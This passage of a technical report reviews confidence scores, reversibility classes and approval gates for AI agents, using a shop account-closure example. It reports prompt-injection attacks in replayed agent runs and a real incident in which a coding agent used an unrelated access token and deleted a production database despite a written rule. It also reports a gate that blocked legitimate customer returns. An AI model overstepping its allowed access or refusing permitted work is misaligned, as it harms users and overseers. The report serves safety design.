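| Fault | Tool selection | Parameters | Sequence | Coverage | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No export | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| No confirmation email | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.88 |
| Deletes the wrong account | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

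The wrong deletion gets full marks because the parameter label checks argument names, not values. The labels also overlap, although Verma and colleagues describe the four aspects as orthogonal. Tool selection and coverage are identical whenever a plan has no unneeded tools. Leaving out the export lowers three of the four labels, including sequence accuracy, which falls because every later step moves up one position.

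*Agent Planning Benchmark* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to label errors in a plan by comparing it with a reference solution. The six error types are misunderstanding the goal, incompleteness, breaking a constraint, faulty logic, misusing a tool and hallucination. One plan can have several. The table shows how often four of the twelve tested models made three of these types of error when they had to write a whole plan in advance.

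| Model | Correct plans | Incomplete | Breaks a constraint | Faulty logic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 74.5% | 2.9% | 16.4% | 6.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.3% | 6.5% | 16.7% | 6.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36.5% | 31.9% | 28.0% | 17.5% |
| Qwen3VL-235B | 21.8% | 17.8% | 44.6% | 32.7% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash left out necessary work almost twice as often as it made logical errors, while Qwen3VL-235B did the opposite. Incompleteness is therefore not just a by-product of generally poor planning. A "correct" plan must also fully satisfy the task, so the benchmark's correctness label is an overall label.

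*Tool-Aware Planning in Contact Center AI* (Nathan, Guha and Kumar, 2026) scores seven aspects of plans for answering questions about customer calls, using a separate prompt for each. The tool-usage completeness score checks only whether a plan uses both the database and the call transcripts when a question needs both. The broader query adherence score checks whether the plan would fully answer the question if executed perfectly.

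The weights for combining the scores were chosen so that each reference plan scored higher than its earlier drafts. Claude Sonnet 4 scored higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet on tool-usage completeness (8.5 against 7.1 out of 10), but its total was lower (79.9 against 84.8 out of 100), mainly because of formatting. A team that chose a model by its total score could therefore get better-formatted plans with more omissions.

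### What a separate score has to add

A model asked to score a plan's correctness and completeness separately might give its general impression under both labels. Separate scores are informative only if they meet four requirements.

| Requirement | Test |
|---|---|
| Each score predicts its own label | Compare completeness scores with completeness labels, using AUROC and the Brier score |
| It adds to one overall score | Predict success with and without it, on tasks that played no part in the fitting |
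| It isn't a copy of another score | Change one aspect of a plan and see which scores change |
| It points to a different response | Compare results when the response depends on the aspect with results when it doesn't |

To test for added value, a developer can fit two models:

log-odds of success = b₀ + b₁ × overall score

log-odds of success = b₀ + b₁ × overall score + b₂ × completeness score

The larger model never fits worse than the smaller one on the data used for fitting, even if the completeness scores are random, so the comparison needs new data. The developer should hold back whole tasks, not just individual runs, because the larger model could otherwise predict better just by identifying which tasks are hard.

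Both models should also include the number of steps. Matsnev replaced every confidence score in GPT-5.1's ALFWorld runs with a random number and took the geometric mean for each run. These means still predicted success with an AUROC of at least 0.92, because failed runs were longer.

Two scores can correlate highly without one being a copy of the other, since hard tasks tend to produce plans that are both incorrect and incomplete. The shop could get clearer evidence by taking good closure plans and making two altered versions of each. The figures below are invented.

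| Version of the plan | Separate scores (correct, complete) | Copied scores (correct, complete) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.92, 0.90 | 0.92, 0.90 |
| Export removed | 0.90, 0.45 | 0.65, 0.62 |
| Refund to the wrong card | 0.40, 0.88 | 0.63, 0.64 |

From the copied scores, the shop could tell that both altered plans were flawed, but not whether to add a step or correct one.

### Clarity of the request

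In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, Matsnev (2026) asked agents for two numbers at every step. The first, action confidence, is how confident the agent is that its next action will bring the task closer to completion. The second, request uncertainty, runs from 0, when the request has exactly one interpretation, to 1, when critical details are missing. The agent had to ask for clarification if request uncertainty reached 0.5.

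Matsnev ran five models on WebShop and ALFWorld tasks after removing details from half the requests, such as a product's color or the object to be moved. Two baselines used a single confidence score and could ask for clarification. One of them also kept earlier scores in the agent's history.

The table gives means over the five models. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of questions that were needed) and recall (the share of incomplete requests that led to a question). Accuracy is the share of all requests for which the agent correctly chose whether to ask. The last row is a simple calculation for comparison.

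| Method | WebShop F1 | WebShop accuracy | ALFWorld F1 | ALFWorld accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One score | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.58 |
| One score, kept in history | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| Two scores | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Always ask | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.50 |

The second score clearly improved on both baselines, but on WebShop the agents' accuracy was no better than chance. GPT-5.1 and GPT-OSS-120B asked more often about complete requests than about incomplete ones. Only GLM-4.7 did well there, with an accuracy of 0.72. On ALFWorld, all five models beat chance. The best threshold also varied between models. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.75 increased DeepSeek-v3.2's F1 on ALFWorld from 0.72 to 0.88 but reduced GPT-5.1's from 0.64 to 0.07.

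The gains may come from other instructions in the two-score prompt rather than from the second score. The prompt also included instructions to be meticulous, to check for any open detail and to consider whether a real user would accept every valid option. The baseline prompts for these tasks included only an instruction to seek clarification if the goal was ambiguous. A fair comparison would give the single-score agents the same additional instructions.

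Matsnev also reports that request uncertainty predicted failure less well than action confidence. This would suggest that the two scores are not duplicates, but the published figures appear to treat high request uncertainty as a forecast of success. For GLM-4.7 on ALFWorld, where 75% of runs succeeded, one version of request uncertainty has a Brier score of 0.747, about the same as always forecasting a 0% chance of success.

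When higher request uncertainty was treated as a sign of failure, its average over each run had a mean AUROC of 0.67 on the standard WebShop tasks, compared with 0.80 for action confidence. On ALFWorld, request uncertainty had a mean AUROC of 0.47 and action confidence 0.61. The two scores therefore overlapped on WebShop, where failed runs tended to have both higher request uncertainty and lower action confidence. Matsnev did not test whether combining them would predict failure better than action confidence alone.

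### Estimating how much is missing

*SeekerGym* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on completeness. It tested whether models can estimate how much relevant information they have found. In each task, an agent received the abstract of one of 120 Wikipedia articles or one of 80 surveys of machine learning research, then searched for the document's remaining passages. The best agents found 42.5% of the passages in the Wikipedia articles and 29.2% of those in the surveys.

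To test the estimates separately from the searching, Kim and colleagues gave six models identical sets of retrieved passages and asked what share of the document each set covered. They measured accuracy with

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared deviations from the mean)

Perfect estimates give 1, guessing the mean share every time gives 0, and anything worse gives a negative value. The margin is how far an interval must extend on either side of an estimate to contain the true share 90% of the time.

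| Model | R², Wikipedia | Margin, Wikipedia | R², surveys | Margin, surveys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-oss-120b | 0.43 | 0.38 | 0.45 | 0.37 |
| GPT-oss-20b | 0.08 | 0.46 | 0.04 | 0.48 |
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.13 | 0.51 | −0.21 | 0.53 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-30B | −0.38 | 0.57 | −0.35 | 0.56 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | −0.53 | 0.56 | −0.43 | 0.56 |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | −1.55 | 0.74 | −1.41 | 0.72 |

Four of the six models did worse than a constant guess, giving a negative R². All of them tended to overestimate coverage when they had almost none of the document, and Gemini often reported near-complete coverage with very little of it. GPT-4o-mini rarely identified a nearly complete set as such. Estimates with a negative R² may still rank sets usefully, and recalibration could correct a consistent bias.

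Even the narrowest margin is too wide for a strict gate. Kim and colleagues propose that an agent stop searching once its estimate minus the margin reaches a required level. Since no estimate can exceed 1, GPT-oss-120b could never demonstrate more than 62% coverage of a Wikipedia article under this rule, and Gemini could never demonstrate more than 26%.

Completeness is easier to judge when a developer knows in advance what the task needs. The shop can list the six steps of a closure and check each plan against them, but an agent researching an unfamiliar subject has no such list. Kim and colleagues used the passages of one document as a substitute, treating them as everything there was to find, and measured missing information rather than missing actions.

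### Feasibility under partial information

A plan can also fail when its steps run exactly as intended. Suppose the export tool covers only the last two years of orders, and the agent doesn't know this. The export produces a valid file, but the older records are missing, and running the export more carefully wouldn't add them.

Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *When Planning Fails Despite Correct Execution*, attribute such failures to a gap between two judgments: whether a plan looks feasible given what the agent knows, and whether it is feasible given all the facts. Their system uses three agents with different memories. The planner remembers attempts that failed, the diagnoser remembers attempts that worked, and the executor remembers both. At each round:

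1. The planner proposes nine candidate plans for the next step.
2. Each agent rates every plan's feasibility from 1 to 5.
3. Each agent predicts how the other two would rate it.
4. The system calculates log(own rating) − log(mean predicted rating) for each agent and averages the results.
5. The plan with the highest average goes ahead.

The formula favors plans that agents rate higher than they expect others to, although Wang and colleagues describe it as choosing plans whose ratings stay stable across agents. A plan gets zero if every agent rates it 5 and expects others to rate it 5, and it also gets zero if both numbers are 1.

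When the planner would have chosen a different plan, the diagnoser also writes a constraint into the planner's memory for later rounds. The table shows accuracy on four sets of questions, using Qwen3-Coder-30B.

| Version | Bamboogle | 2Wiki | HotpotQA | GAIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither part | 45.9% | 40.0% | 51.3% | 10.2% |
| Plan selection only | 46.7% | 36.8% | 49.0% | 10.2% |
| Selection and constraints | 58.1% | 51.8% | 61.0% | 15.2% |
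| Averaged ratings and constraints | 56.3% | 52.3% | 50.7% | 11.6% |

The full system was much more accurate, but selecting plans by their feasibility ratings did not help by itself, and it lowered accuracy on two of the four sets. Once the constraints were in place, how the system combined the ratings did matter, since averaging them lowered accuracy on HotpotQA by 10 percentage points. Wang and colleagues measured only the accuracy of the final answers, so their results don't show whether a plan rated 5 was more likely to be feasible than a plan rated 3.

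Sun and colleagues tested feasibility more directly with 400 tasks that had no solution. GPT-5 refused 80% of those with contradictory requirements and 75% of those that lacked a necessary tool, but only 40% of those with missing information. The corresponding rates for Claude Sonnet 4.5 were 72%, 16% and 19%. These rates measure yes-or-no refusals rather than graded feasibility scores, but they show that an agent's willingness to write a plan is poor evidence that the plan can work.

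### Seven self-assessments compared

*Beyond Confidence* (Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) is the best test of whether separate scores add value, although its 38 tasks are not agent plans. The researchers asked 12 models to answer questions in areas such as coding, mathematics and translation, then rate themselves from 1 to 10. Besides confidence, the models rated their effort, understanding, ability, pleasantness, self-esteem and the question's relevance to their goals. The researchers treated the ratings purely as signals, without assuming that models have such experiences.

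Ratings of effort and ability usually predicted errors better than confidence did. The best rating for each model had an AUROC about 7 to 10 percentage points higher than confidence alone, though picking the best of seven ratings after seeing the results makes the gain look larger than it is. Pleasantness, self-esteem and goal relevance each added almost nothing.

Bhattacharyya and colleagues measured what each rating added using McFadden's pseudo-R², which compares a model's log-likelihood with that of a constant forecast. Adding effort to confidence raised the pseudo-R² by up to 0.14 on hard tasks, and adding all six ratings raised it by up to 0.17. Effort was most useful on tasks that required reasoning, while ability and confidence were more useful for recalling facts.

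Whether the ratings helped depended on how they were combined. The table shows the mean change in AUROC compared with confidence alone. Random forests and gradient boosting learn from examples how to combine the ratings.

| Combination | Proprietary models, standard tasks | Proprietary models, hard tasks | Open models, standard tasks | Open models, hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | −0.121 | −0.110 | −0.068 | −0.100 |
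| Random forest | +0.033 | +0.082 | +0.092 | +0.147 |
| Gradient boosting | +0.053 | +0.107 | +0.107 | +0.169 |

A developer who asked for seven ratings and averaged them would have done better to ask only for confidence.

Considering several aspects before answering also helped some models decide when to decline. Claude 4.5 Sonnet answered 28.2% of hard questions correctly when it had to answer all of them. When it could decline, its accuracy on the questions it answered was 35.2% after it considered its confidence alone and 41.5% after it considered confidence, effort and ability. For Gemini 3.0 Flash, accuracy rose only from 52.4% to 53.2%.

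These ratings don't measure separate aspects of a plan, such as correctness or completeness. A high effort rating is a sign that an answer may be wrong, but it doesn't show which part to fix. The results support asking more than one question to improve an overall forecast, but they give weaker support for using separate scores to decide what to repair.

### Correctness and completeness on tool-calling plans

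No published study appears to have tested whether separate correctness and completeness scores for tool-calling plans predict success better than one overall score. Verma and colleagues come closest, having asked six judge models to score tool selection, parameters, sequence and coverage as 0, 0.5 or 1 and compared the scores with the calculated labels. The benchmark has 3,808 tasks, and the full comparison includes 321,648 evaluations.

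Agreement is 1 minus the absolute difference between the judge's score and the label, averaged over the four aspects. On hard requests without a reference plan, all six judges scored between 77% and 82%, regardless of size. These scores may be less impressive than they sound, because a judge that gave every plan full marks would have an agreement equal to the average label. It would score 80% if the labels averaged 0.80.

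More reasoning barely changed the judges' agreement, raising it by at most 0.3 percentage points. Detailed scoring instructions for each aspect raised agreement by 4.8 to 6.5 points for one pairing of judge and planner. For another pairing, the instructions had a smaller effect and reduced agreement on hard requests. Each judge gave all four scores in a single reply, so its score for one aspect could have influenced the others.

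The study therefore covers only the first requirement, that each score predicts its own label. Verma and colleagues did not run the plans or test whether the four scores together predicted success better than a single score.

The indirect evidence supports a limited case for separate scores. Incomplete plans and illogical plans are different problems, and how common each one is varies by model. Extra self-assessments can improve a forecast if a developer uses past outcomes to learn how to combine them. But models often estimate completeness badly, and nobody has shown that a completeness score would detect a missing export when an overall score did not.

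### When one score is enough

If a gate can only run or hold a deletion, and every kind of failure does the same harm, it needs only the joint probability that every aspect of the plan is right. Two plans with a joint probability of 0.75 should get the same treatment, even if one is more likely to be incomplete and the other is more likely to be incorrect. Aspect scores might help a developer estimate that probability, but the gate would not have to use them separately.

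A single score can also cover several aspects. In Bouchard and Chauhan's self-assessment prompts, an agent succeeds only if it achieves the user's goals "correctly and completely". One of the prompts lists partial completion, wrong arguments, skipped confirmations and unrequested actions as failures. This approach needs only one label per run, taken from the outcome.

Separate scores need more data. If the shop has 500 past closures and 4% of the plans left out a necessary step, it has only 20 examples of incomplete plans for fitting and testing a completeness score. Separate thresholds also hold more good plans. If each of four scores wrongly flags 10% of good plans, and these errors are independent, a gate that requires all four to pass will hold 34% of good plans.

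Asking for more scores could also distract the agent. In Matsnev's experiments, mean task success fell from 28.6% with one score to 27.8% when the agent kept its earlier scores, and to 27.0% with two scores. This average decline is small enough to be due to chance. On REAL, a set of tasks on simulated websites, GPT-5.1's success rate fell from 32.1% with one score to 19.2% with two. Matsnev found that agents in failed runs often spent much of their reasoning on whether the request was clear. A developer could avoid this distraction by having a separate model produce the scores.

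Separate scores are most useful when they change what happens after a deletion is held. For example, the shop can add a missing export itself, but it has to ask the customer which of two accounts to close. A practical design would use one calibrated forecast to decide whether to hold the deletion, and aspect scores to show the reviewer where to look first. A wrong aspect score would then waste some of the reviewer's time but would not let a bad deletion through. The shop doesn't need a score for known requirements, because a few lines of code can check that a plan includes an export before it deletes an account.

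## Telling reversible actions from irreversible ones

To judge whether anyone could undo a mistake, a developer has to find out what the system saves before each action, who can restore it and who else the action affects, because none of the confidence scores so far measures whether a mistake is reversible.

### What an exact undo requires

Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for exact restoration:

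1. The full earlier state exists in a version history or in a copy made before the action.
2. Whoever is responsible for the action can already write that state back, without anyone else's help.
3. Nobody outside has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

An action that meets only the first condition is not reversible. Suppose the shop's audit log holds every field of a deleted account. If the agent has no permission to recreate the account, the deletion fails the second condition. If a delivery partner has already responded to the deletion by erasing its own copy of the customer's details, it fails the third as well.

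Compensation is a weaker standard than exact restoration, although the difference can be tiny. When Waghmare and Sufi created a table with automatic row numbering in a SQLite database and then deleted it, an empty internal table remained, which few users would object to.

### Why the tool's name is not enough

The same tool can be harmless with one set of arguments and destructive with another. A database query that begins with SELECT normally only reads, but it can call a function that changes data. In Waghmare and Sufi's study, an AI assistant recommended classing a browser's search tool as "no effect" because it missed an option that writes the results to a file.

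Whether an action can be reversed also depends on the environment. Waghmare and Sufi typed text into web pages, closed the tab and reopened it through the browser. Chromium and Firefox restored unsaved text in a plain text box, but Safari did not. None of the three restored text from a rich text editor, which supports formatting. The tests used different automation methods, so the browsers may not explain the whole difference. Still, labeling "close tab" as always reversible or always irreversible would be wrong in some of these cases.

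Undoing an action can also be harmful if someone else has changed the data since. Waghmare and Sufi tested three ways of undoing an agent's edit after a colleague had edited the same file. Each method's result was the same for all four test files.

| After the agent's edit | Restore the saved file | Restore only if nothing has changed | Merge the versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody edits the file | Restores it exactly | Restores it exactly | Restores it exactly |
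| A colleague edits another paragraph | Erases the colleague's work | Stops and leaves the file alone | Removes only the agent's edit |
| A colleague edits the same line | Erases the colleague's work | Stops and leaves the file alone | Stops and leaves the file alone |

Restoring the saved file always brought back the original state, so a test that checked only for that state would have passed despite the lost work. Similarly, in the version-control system Git, if a colleague has committed work since the agent did, the usual command for undoing the latest commit removes the colleague's commit from the branch and leaves the agent's in place.

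### Five classes and a registry of tools

Waghmare and Sufi turn these conditions into five classes, each with a suggested policy. The last column applies them to the account closure.

| Class | Criterion | Suggested policy | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing outside the agent changes | Act | Read the balance |
| R1, restorable | The action meets all three conditions | Act, then notify | Export records to the shop's own storage |
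| R2, compensable | A known further action reaches an acceptable state at a bounded cost | Ask, or use a pre-approved budget | Refund the balance |
| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs another person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time | Delete an account that only the database team can restore |
| R4, irreversible | The action discloses information or destroys something for good | Never act without explicit authorization | Delete an account with no backup |

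The tested software uses a slightly modified policy. It asks for approval for actions classed R2 or above and otherwise leaves the user's existing permissions in force. A tool takes the class of its most serious effect unless a rule about its arguments identifies a safer use. An unknown tool counts as R4.

One registry covers 536 tools on 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to software. It lists 62% of the tools as having no effect, 21% as irreversible, 6% as restorable and 3% as compensable.

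MCP tools can already carry labels such as "read-only" and "destructive". Waghmare and Sufi translated these labels into their own classes for the 481 tools they could compare, and 118 tools (24.5%) came out in a different class. All 13 compensable tools differed because the native labels can't express compensation. For 61 tools, the difference would change whether the gate asks for approval. With the native labels, the gate would let 20 tools run that it would hold under the registry, including ten that the registry lists as irreversible but whose native label is "read-only". It would also hold 41 tools that it would let run under the registry.

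These figures show how much the labels disagree, but not which set is right. The registry's entries are drafts written with AI assistance, and a review of them produced much more disagreement. Sufi rated 148 tools, mostly by approving an AI's suggestions in batches. The ratings matched the registry's for only 75 tools, and were higher for 67 and lower for six. The sample included all 31 tools the registry lists as restorable, but Sufi gave that rating to only two. The restorable class matters most for a gate because it lets an agent change something without asking first. Some of the disagreement came from different assumptions about who could carry out the recovery and whether outsiders might see the change.

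Waghmare and Sufi then replayed 2,158 recorded runs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet and counted the points where different gates would have paused the agent. Some runs contained prompt injections, instructions that an attacker hides in material the agent reads. The attack succeeded in 47 runs, and the researchers could identify the call responsible in 29 of them.

| What the gate holds | Attack calls held, of 29 | Pauses in 1,209 ordinary runs | Successful ordinary runs with no pause, of 770 |
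|---|---|---|---|
| High-severity actions | 9 | 1,087 | 312 |
| Anything that writes | 18 | 1,895 | 118 |
| R2 and above, with a session guard | 29 | 1,904 | 119 |

The session guard is a rule that takes earlier steps into account. Once an agent has read any data, the guard raises to R4 any call that could send data out, unless the destination is on an approved list. This includes visits to web pages, because an agent can put private data in the address it requests. With the guard, the gate held 11 more attack calls than with the simple rule about writing, and all 11 depended on how the guard treats web visits. When Waghmare and Sufi counted the visits as ordinary reads, the gate held 18 calls, the same as with the simple rule.

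The gate would also have interrupted 651 of the 770 ordinary runs that succeeded, or 85%. Gating on reversibility class alone therefore still interrupts too often. The replay covered only one model and could not show what agents or users would have done after a pause. Waghmare and Sufi state that their evidence does not establish the registry's accuracy or a reduction in real-world harm.

### Searching for a way back

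A gate can try to find a way to undo an action before allowing it, instead of looking up the action's class. In *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026), an expert records which tools reverse or compensate for which others. Before each call that would change something, the program checks these records against the current state and looks for a sequence of calls that would reverse the change. Each step of that sequence gets a score.

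| What the expert recorded | Score |
|---|---|
| Another tool exactly reverses the action | w |
| The action is reversible while some condition holds | w if the condition holds, otherwise 0 |
| Another tool partly compensates for it | w × (1 − loss) |
| The action uses up something irreplaceable | 0 |
| The action has an outside effect, such as a sent message | 0 |

Here w is the expert's confidence in the record, and loss is a number between 0 and 1 for what the compensation fails to recover. The score of a whole undo sequence π is that of its weakest step u:

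φ(π) = min φ(u)

The gate refuses a call if it finds no complete sequence or if the score is below 0.80.

Suppose the shop's expert gives the refund a w of 0.95 and a loss of 0.10. Asking for the money back then scores 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855. Deleting the export file exactly reverses the export and scores 1.00. A sequence that undoes both steps scores 0.855 and passes. Adding the account deletion, which has no inverse, brings the score to 0, so the gate blocks the plan. If the refund's loss were 0.20, the refund would score 0.76 and the gate would block it too.

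These scores reflect both how much an undo would restore and how sure the expert is, so they are not probabilities that the undo will work. A score of 0.855 could mean that 14.5% will definitely be lost, or that the expert thinks the action can be reversed exactly but has some doubt. A sequence's score is the minimum across its steps, so ten compensable steps can score the same as one. The program adds up losses only to choose between sequences that have already passed.

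Kang and colleagues compared POLAR with two alternatives: no gate, and a language model acting as a critic. They wrote a simple prompt asking the critic to answer REVERSIBLE or IRREVERSIBLE, but the published comparison uses a fuller two-stage critic that also reads the run so far. They tested six agent models on customer-service tasks from τ²-bench, with 150 attempted runs for each combination of model, domain and gate. The table shows the reward averaged over the six models.

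| Domain | No gate | Model as critic | POLAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.47 |
| Retail | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| Telecom | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.10 |

POLAR beat the critic for all six models on the airline tasks, but in only two of the other 12 combinations. On the airline tasks, POLAR helped the four weaker agents and hurt the two strongest.

Even the airline gains may have little to do with finding ways to undo changes, because a weak agent may do better when it can change less. In a separate test with Qwen3-8B, Kang and colleagues accepted only exact inverses. The airline records contain none, so the gate blocked nearly every change. Reward still rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full system.

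The retail results show the drawback of refusing actions because they are irreversible. POLAR most often blocked returns and exchanges, which customers may legitimately request. With GPT-OSS-120B as the agent, it blocked 150 returns of delivered items, and the average retail reward fell from 0.46 to 0.21. Nobody labeled the blocked calls as harmful or harmless, so the results don't show how much damage the gate prevented. The account closure can't be undone, which is a good reason to ask the customer before deleting, but a permanent refusal would leave the shop unable to close accounts.

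### Costs that a better agent cannot remove

Both methods take the shop's tools as given. *Revisable by Design* argues that the tools themselves limit how well an agent can recover. It considers a user who changes a request while the agent is working, so that some completed actions no longer fit. An action that only read something needs no undoing, and one with an exact inverse can be undone by running that inverse. A compensable action can be partly made up for, but always with some loss. After an irreversible action, the agent can no longer fully satisfy the new request.

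These results follow directly from the definitions of the classes. In practice, they mean that once the shop's agent has deleted the wrong account, a more capable model cannot bring it back. According to the paper, the only ways to reduce the damage from such a mistake are to add compensating operations, make actions reversible by default or restructure the work so that irreversible steps come later. A better agent can still help by making fewer mistakes.

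The paper measures how exposed a task is to irreversible actions by its reversibility ratio, the share of available tools that either change nothing or have an exact inverse. For the account closure, three of the six tools qualify (identity check, balance lookup and export), so the ratio is 0.50. If the shop replaced immediate deletion with a scheduled deletion it could cancel, the ratio would rise to 0.67. The ratio counts tools, not calls, so it can mislead when an agent uses one tool much more than the others.

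Knowing the classes also helps an agent decide how much work to undo. The paper's method finds the earliest compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with the new request, returns to the point just before it and replans. In 1,008 simulated runs with DeepSeek-V3, this method scored 3.07 out of 5 for quality and restarting from scratch scored 3.17, a difference that could be due to chance. The method discarded an average of 0.78 completed steps, compared with 11.41 for a restart. An agent that knew the final request from the start scored 3.79, so recovery did not make up for having acted before the final request was known.

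### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car-rental companies use for reservations, payments and customer records. In April 2026, its coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in staging, a test environment separate from the live service. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, the company's founder, Jer Crane, writes that the agent ran into mismatched credentials and decided to fix the problem by deleting a volume, the storage that holds a database.

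The agent searched for an access token and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web domains and did not know it could also delete data. The agent then sent a single `volumeDelete` request to Railway, which hosted the database. The request deleted the live database in about nine seconds. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* gives the date as April 24.

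When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion "would be scoped to staging only" and had not checked whether the two environments shared the volume. A model's account of its own behavior may not reflect what caused it, but the agent could have looked up the deletion's scope before acting. The agent also had a written instruction not to run destructive commands unless the user requested them, but nothing enforced that instruction when it called Railway.

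Accounts of the backups conflict because the earliest were published before the data was recovered. Crane wrote that the deletion had also destroyed the volume's backups, which Railway kept in the same volume, and that the newest usable copy was three months old. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell Crane whether it could recover the data. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reported that the backups had been wiped.

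Railway gives a different account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, where its employee Mahmoud Abdelwahab writes that the deletion made the backups look unavailable in Railway's interface. The company also keeps separate disaster backups at another site, whether or not a customer has set up backups. Abdelwahab reports that Railway recovered all the customer's data. Crane confirmed the recovery two days after the deletion. Leib (2026) reports in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* that both Crane and Railway's chief executive said the recovery took 30 minutes once they were in direct contact.

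Recovering the data did not undo the outage. On Saturday, customers arrived to collect cars from rental companies that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping those companies reconstruct reservations from payment histories, calendars and emails.

The same deletion through Railway's website would have been easy to reverse, because the website delayed deletions by 48 hours and the programming interface did not. In antjanlaban's *Postgres volume lost* (2026), another customer reported deleting the wrong volume through the same request earlier, on April 13. A Railway employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent, and that the 48-hour window applied only to the website.

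If we consider only the data, the same action therefore fell into three of Waghmare and Sufi's classes. It was restorable through the website and irreversible according to the employee's reply. For PocketOS, the data turned out to be hard to recover, because recovery depended on reaching the right person at Railway. A label attached to the words "delete volume" could not have distinguished these cases.

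Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026) then announced that deletions through the API would also wait 48 hours, and Abdelwahab reports a similar delay for deleting backups. If an agent makes the same wrong guess about a volume, the owner now has two days to restore the data.

### Making a wrong guess recoverable

A soft delete, like Railway's, hides or disables data first and destroys it later. Suppose 3 in 100 of the shop's account deletions are wrong and customers report 90% of those mistakes before the waiting period ends. Permanent losses then fall from 3 in 100 deletions to 3 in 1,000, even if the agent and its confidence scores don't improve. The benefit depends on how quickly someone notices the mistake. A missing live database is obvious within minutes, but the shop might not discover an empty export until an auditor asks for it a year later.

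The waiting period also has to cover every action that can cause the same loss. Railway's documentation warns that wiping a volume, as opposed to deleting it, still destroys all its backups. In the support thread *Volume data loss*, a customer's tables were empty although the volume itself was healthy, and Railway's automated reply said that Railway had no automatic snapshots to restore them from. An agent could therefore cause a permanent loss by emptying a table, even though deleting the whole volume can now be undone.

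Someone must also have the authority to restore the data. Railway emails the restoration link to a workspace's administrators, according to an automated reply in *Attach and detach on a soft-deleted volume didn't work as expected*. An agent working for a developer without administrator rights would need another person's help, so its deletion would not meet the second condition for exact restoration. But this arrangement also prevents the agent from interfering with the recovery.

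If a user can end the waiting period early, that operation needs its own gate. Roboflow's *Soft delete for projects, versions, and Workflows* describes a trash folder that keeps deleted items for 30 days unless a user empties it sooner. By contrast, when a Railway customer asked for an immediate deletion in *Detached volume cannot be deleted* (2026), the automated reply said that nobody could shorten the 48-hour waiting period.

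Soft deletes also add work for developers. If the shop only marks accounts as deleted, all other queries have to exclude them. In *Soft Deletion Probably Isn't Worth It*, Willison describes moving deleted records to a separate table instead, where staff can recover them and the shop can easily erase them when the retention period ends.

**Snapshots** save a copy of data before an action changes it. Waghmare and Sufi require the system to confirm that the copy exists before the call runs. If the system can't confirm this, the action returns to its original class. The copy should also survive the action, so a snapshot stored inside a volume that the agent may delete doesn't protect against that deletion.

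The system can avoid erasing later work by restoring a value only if nobody has changed it since the agent did. Waghmare and Sufi tested this on database rows. Their method undid the agent's change when only other rows had changed since, and it left the row alone when someone had edited it again. The system can also restore the old data to a separate copy, as Railway's point-in-time recovery does, so that staff can compare the two versions.

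Snapshots help only with data the shop controls, not with payments or messages. In Waghmare and Sufi's replay, saving copies of private files removed one of the 1,904 pauses in ordinary runs.

**Drafts** separate preparing an action from carrying it out. Railway's website collects changes to a project for review, and none takes effect until the user deploys them. danniel-porto's *The railway agent WIPED my production database volume!* (2026) describes a case in which Railway's agent reported erasing a customer's database volume and creating a new one. According to the automated reply, both changes were only proposals, which the system had discarded without applying.

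The same approach works for email, where writing a draft is reversible but sending it is not. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (Iyer and Babu, 2026) gives the two actions different risk levels and proposes hiding the sending tool from the agent until a trusted source has confirmed the recipient. A draft protects the customer only if a person or a reliable check examines it before it is sent.

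**Reordering** puts reversible work and checks before the irreversible step. Iyer and Babu score each possible path to a goal, and the agent takes the path with the lowest score:

score = number of steps + λ × total risk

Low-risk steps such as lookups have a risk of 0, reversible changes 1, and irreversible or externally visible actions 4. The developer chooses λ, which sets how many extra steps are worth taking to avoid risk. Suppose the customer only wants the account to stop working. Deleting it takes one step and scores 1 + 4λ. Looking up the account, suspending it and checking the result takes three steps and scores 3 + λ. The agent picks the plan with the lower score. With the default λ of 2, the scores are 9 and 5, so it suspends the account. With λ = 0.5, they are 3 and 3.5, so it deletes the account.

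When the customer does want a deletion, the shop can combine these methods.

| Original step | Revised step | What happens if the agent is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Refund the balance | Show the customer the amount, then refund it | The customer can correct the amount before money moves |
| Export the records | Export them, then open the file and count the records | The agent can repeat the export |
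| Delete the account | Suspend it and schedule deletion in 30 days | The shop can cancel the deletion |
| Email a confirmation | Email the deletion date and a link to cancel | The customer can stop the deletion |

Although the email is still irreversible, it now lets the customer catch the agent's other mistakes. The final deletion is irreversible too, but by then the shop has checked the export and the customer has had 30 days to object, so the gate no longer depends on the agent being right when it first proposes the deletion.

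## The confidence an action should require

A waiting period or a backup reduces the harm from a wrong deletion, but the gate still needs a rule for which actions to run immediately and which to check first. That rule depends on how much time and effort a check takes and how much loss it can prevent.

### Deriving the threshold from costs

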